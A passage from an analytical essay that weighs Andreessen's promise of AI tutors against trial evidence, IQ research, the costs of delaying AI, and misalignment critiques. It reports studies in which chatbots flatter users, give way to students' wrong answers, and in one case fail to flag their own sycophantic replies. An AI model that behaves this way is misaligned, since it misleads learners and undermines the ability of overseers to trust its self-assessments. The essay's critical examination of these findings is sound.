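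But two problems a week is a low threshold, and only 6 percent of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week. The figure also measures problems solved, not conversations with the tutor. Khan Academy did well in Tennessee too by that kind of measure, since students worked on about four skills a week, but they seldom asked Khanmigo for help. Teachers can get students to practise by assigning the work, but getting them to discuss their mistakes with an AI appears to be much harder.

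Governments are expanding access. Estonia began a programme called AI Leap in the 2025–26 school year, aiming to reach about 20,000 upper-secondary students. In December 2025 El Salvador and the AI company xAI announced a plan to bring the chatbot Grok to more than a million public-school students within two years. The UK government said in January 2026 that it wanted AI tutoring tools in schools by the end of 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. These are targets for access, and together they cover only a small fraction of the world's children.

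### Effort and human attention

Low use also bears on two objections in Fast Company Middle East's *AI will never substitute teachers. This failed experiment shows why*, which quotes Andreessen's tutor prediction. The first is that AI can't replace the student's work, because learning takes effort and tools that make schoolwork easier tend to prevent it. The second is that AI can't replace the teacher's work, because learning is also social and children do better the more human attention they get.

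The point about effort applies well to the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial, which let students finish their practice without learning the maths, but less well to Khanmigo, which wouldn't do the work for them. The Tennessee gains probably came from students' own practice, which supports the idea that effort matters, but not that an AI tutor must reduce it. However, few students may want to talk to a tutor that makes them do the work. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. The child in Andreessen's 2026 example is that kind of keen student.

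The claim about human attention is harder to judge. The article's main example is Ed, a chatbot for Los Angeles schools whose maker, AllHere, furloughed staff and suspended services in 2024. One company's collapse is weak evidence about how children learn. The literacy trials are more relevant, and they support a modest version of the claim. Children used the AI more when a person encouraged them, though the increase was a few minutes a week. In Tennessee, too, an adult ran each session, and students practised their maths but still ignored the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may be the key ingredient in personalized learning, but their trial had no comparison group with human tutors.

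Google's trial in British schools compared an AI tutor with human tutors, and the AI, with experts checking its messages, did at least as well. However, Oreopoulos and Low note that the software presented the tutor as a human and opened the chat automatically when a student's answer revealed a misconception. The trial therefore doesn't show whether children will try as hard for a tutor they know is a machine.

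## Whether the tutor claim counts against AI risk

Even if low use were solved and most children had an AI tutor that taught them well, Andreessen's conclusion that fears about AI are misplaced and companies should build it as fast as they can would still depend on three other conditions. The tutors would have to make people more intelligent in a way that improves their lives, the benefit would have to outweigh any safety that a slower pace could add, and AI would have to stay under human control.

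### From tutoring to intelligence

Andreessen's evidence that intelligence improves lives is about people's own intelligence. An AI assistant could help people without changing their intelligence, but a tutor is supposed to make the child more capable.

There is good evidence that teaching can do this. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by roughly 1 to 5 points. (IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.) The estimate depends heavily on the method:

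| What the researchers compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with more and less education, allowing for an earlier intelligence test | 1.2 points |
| People before and after a law made children stay at school longer | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff for starting school | 5.2 points |

The 5.2 is the least useful figure for predicting effects on adults. The children were about ten when tested, nearly half the tests covered things schools teach directly, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. The 1.2 is also open to dispute. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that an early intelligence test is an imperfect measure, so some of the advantage credited to higher education may have been there beforehand. The middle figure comes from a stronger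 design. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites an estimate of 3.7 points per year from that reform, based on tests of over 100,000 men entering military service.

So Andreessen has fairly good reason to think that better education could raise measured intelligence. But these are the effects of a whole year of school, and an AI tutor adds to only a small part of one. None of the tutoring trials described above reported effects on intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also couldn't tell whether schooling improves general ability or only particular skills, and they knew of no study that tested whether the extra IQ points themselves lead to better jobs or health. Andreessen's argument requires the extra points to have such effects, because he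 infers his list of benefits from higher intelligence.

Andreessen could instead argue that an AI assistant would help people do better without making them more intelligent. This version of his argument is probably stronger, but it needs different evidence. That intelligent people do well doesn't show that people with AI assistants do, since part of being intelligent is knowing when to ask for help and when an answer is wrong. An assistant also helps with whatever its user wants. In critical notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that human intelligence produced weapons as well as medicines, and that the essay counts only the successes.

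### What a delay costs

The tutor claim gives more support to an argument about the opportunity cost of delaying AI, meaning the benefits people give up by waiting. Andreessen doesn't use the term, but he calls developing AI a moral obligation to "our children", and the argument behind that is easy to reconstruct. If a rule delays good tutors by five years, a child who is ten today will be fifteen when they arrive and will have missed five years of tutoring. The loss is greatest for children with no good teacher. The delay would also postpone medicines and economic growth.

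This is a real cost, and anyone who wants to slow AI down should be able to say what the delay would buy. The comparison can be written as a simple rule. A delay is worth its cost when

reduction in risk × size of the loss > yearly benefit × years of delay.

These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose AI tutors would be worth $100 billion a year to the world, and a safety regulation would delay them by two years, at a cost of $200 billion. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Dividing $200 billion by $100 trillion gives 0.002, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, for instance from 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

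| What the delay holds back | Yearly benefit | Years of delay | Size of the loss | Risk reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors only | $100 billion | 2 | $100 trillion | 0.2 points |
| Tutors only | $100 billion | 2 | $1 trillion | 20 points |
| All uses of AI | $5 trillion | 2 | $100 trillion | 10 points |
| All uses of AI | $5 trillion | 0.5 | $100 trillion | 2.5 points |

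Andreessen's case is much stronger when it rests on everything AI might do. If tutors were the only benefit, even a small reduction in a very large risk would justify the wait. If tutors' effects are closer to Khanmigo's than to those Bloom reported, the yearly benefit is smaller, and an even smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

The tutor affects only the benefit side of the rule. Andreessen thinks the risk of AI killing people is imaginary, so for him a delay wouldn't reduce it and is never worth having, however good or bad the tutors are. He would add that slowing down lets China get ahead, which could make the world more dangerous. Someone who thinks two years of safety work would cut the risk by several percentage points could accept the delay even if the tutors were superb. Evidence about tutoring can't settle their disagreement about the risk.

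The simple rule also doesn't account for how long each loss would last. A delay would mean two years without AI tutoring, whereas a catastrophe that destroyed the societies that use AI would end it permanently. People who value AI tutors highly therefore have an extra reason to avoid such a catastrophe.

### Whether good tutors need the most advanced models

The calculation assumes that slowing AI down would delay the tutors, but that depends on which AI a rule slows. Many worries about catastrophe concern the most capable models, and the tutoring trials offer little evidence that teaching children requires them. Rori's course was largely scripted, and in Turkey changing the tutor's instructions changed the results even though the model stayed the same. These tutors could all keep running under a limit on training even larger models.

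Better models could still make better tutors. One reason is that they may be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that a simulated student's suggested answer could raise or lower the accuracy of the small model GPT-4.1-nano by up to 15 percent, depending on whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The effect tended to be smaller in more capable models. This difference matters for a promise about every child because children in the poorest schools are the most likely to get the cheapest model.

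A more advanced model might also hold students' attention better, by talking naturally or noticing confusion that a student hasn't put into words. That could help a lot, since low use was the main weakness in Tennessee, but for now it is a guess. Khan Academy responded to low use by changing when the tutor appears and how direct it is, which doesn't require a more powerful model.

Andreessen's concern about regulation is stronger where it involves small developers. He argues that people with sincere fears about AI end up lending credibility to large companies that want rules to keep competitors out. He adds that open-source AI helps students anywhere learn to build and use the technology. A licence that every AI developer had to obtain could stop a five-person company from selling a maths tutor, while OpenAI could easily handle the paperwork. Rules that apply only to the developers of the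 most powerful models would mostly spare the small company, though it could still lose out if the rules prevented the release of a good open model. These risks are a good reason to write narrow rules, but they don't show that there should be no rules at all.

### Whether owning the code means controlling it

A week after the essay appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied with *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. His main objection was that Andreessen never engages with misalignment, the possibility that an AI system will pursue aims its makers or users don't intend. Patel called the idea that people will "completely control any system you build" obviously false, and thought a programmer like Andreessen should know it. He gave the example of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which melted down even though the engineers who built it didn't want it to.

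*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the venture capital firm Point Nine, makes much the same complaint, though it agrees "100%" with Andreessen's list of benefits and is enthusiastic about every child having an AI tutor. It says his essay offers only one sentence of argument about misalignment, which claims that AI has no wants or goals because it isn't alive. It replies with a well-known thought experiment in which a powerful AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns everything within reach into paperclips. That AI doesn't hate anyone and needn't be alive. It does harm because it is very good at pursuing an instruction that left out most of what its makers cared about.

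Point Nine's position is consistent, because a technology can be wonderful for children and also dangerous. The tutor claim therefore gives little support to the rest of the essay.

Andreessen has been accused of talking up his own investments. Jacobs found it ironic that he dismissed AI safety researchers as "paid to be doomers" when he will become far richer if AI succeeds. He does apply a double standard, but Point Nine also invests in AI startups and came to a different view of the risk.

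Andreessen answers the fear of losing control by saying that people own the code. In August 2025 he was still explaining why AI is best understood as code, according to the summary of Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. Language models are software and companies own them, but their engineers don't write each response in advance. They train a model on huge amounts of text and on feedback about which answers people prefer, then test it to find out how it behaves.

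Andreessen also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. His own claim can be tested, at least in part. If ownership brings control, models should reliably do what their makers want, and no maker wants a tutor to tell children that their mistakes are correct.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested for this in two leading models of late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote short test conversations in six subjects, including maths and biology. In each, a simulated student stated a common misconception, the model replied, and the student pushed back. Some students claimed that their notes supported them, some begged not to be told they were wrong, and others defended the mistake with advanced jargon that didn't apply. A good tutor would correct the error kindly.

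The models gave way in about 14 percent of 4,529 test conversations. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to students who wanted to be spared embarrassment (18 percent) and least often to jargon (8 percent), while Claude did the reverse (9 and 18 percent). Kasneci and Kasneci concluded that a model can reason well and still resist social pressure poorly, so the improvement that *Check My Work?* reported in more capable models may not be enough to solve the problem.

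These conversations were artificial and designed to be difficult, so 14 percent isn't an estimate of how often tutors mislead real children. The replies were also hard to judge. Kasneci and Kasneci had the same two models judge them, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic. The researchers themselves settled the 530 cases where the judges disagreed, and judged 520 to be failures. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

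A tutor that gives in to a pupil isn't a threat to humanity, and its makers can often fix it. Kasneci and Kasneci mention that OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025. This gives Andreessen some support, because the company that owned the model could take the update back, but OpenAI had already released it. Such control works when people notice a fault in time and can still reverse it. The people Andreessen dismisses worry that one or both conditions might not hold for future systems, and his point about ownership doesn't address that.

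### What "infinite love" would require

Andreessen thinks the most underestimated quality of AI is "how humanizing it can be". He wrote that talking to an empathetic AI friend helps people cope with adversity, and that medical chatbots are already more empathetic than human doctors. He expects patient and sympathetic AI to make the world "warmer and nicer". Hagy (2023), in *Fortune*, compared Andreessen's constant AI companion to the one in the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI. *Marc Andreessen's vision of the digital daemon* (Carrigan, 2024) calls the companion a "digital daemon" and quotes his list of benefits without arguing against it.

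Gerd Leonhard, a speaker and writer on the future of technology, objected in *Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"* (Futurist Gerd) that even the best simulation of compassion is only a simulation, that people learn with and through other people, and that other humans are what humanize us. His point about simulated compassion may be true without mattering much for maths. A child who finally understands fractions after the tenth patient explanation has learned them, whether or not the software felt anything. The point matters more for a companion that is meant to stay with a child who is growing up, because a parent's love includes a commitment to the child's good that lasts when the child is angry or would rather hear something else.

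A machine could perhaps behave that way without feeling anything. It would have to tell a child that an answer is wrong, that a friend deserves an apology, or that it is time to stop chatting and go outside. It would have to do this for years, with nobody checking most of the conversations. To build such a tutor, developers would have to get an AI system to act reliably in a person's real interests, which is a modest version of the alignment problem. Andreessen therefore can't use the loving tutor as evidence that worries about alignment are foolish, since the tutor can exist only if someone has solved the problem at least this far. Jacobs noticed a related inconsistency in how Andreessen describes AI, as compassionate when he praises it but as mere code when others fear it. If code can act compassionately without wanting anything, it can also cause harm that way.

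Current chatbots often fall short of that kind of care. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not in 51 percent of cases.

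They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one willing to disagree. Those who got the flattering version were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured people's intentions after a single conversation, so the lasting effects could be smaller or larger.

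People's preference for flattering AI is a problem for Andreessen's faith in competition. He expects companies to compete to give everyone a good product, but they may well compete to give people one they like, and students can like a tutor that teaches them badly. A rival to Khanmigo that praised students and did their work for them would probably win more of their time, and a company that trained its model on students' ratings would tend to train it to do the same.

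Children already confide in AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 37 percent of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group said they sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people do. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that only 12 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but it surveyed an older age group some months earlier and asked a narrower question.

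*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes companion chatbots as a place for teenagers to find support and rehearse difficult conversations, but also finds that they can lead to dependence and take the place of friends. Common Sense Media found that 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. A single survey can't show whether lonely children turn to AI or heavy use makes children lonelier.

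*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being later, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use the service themselves, so the result is suggestive at best. It is also weak evidence about a maths tutor that a child uses for only half an hour. But Andreessen promised a companion at every step of a child's development, and these studies are more relevant to that kind of use.
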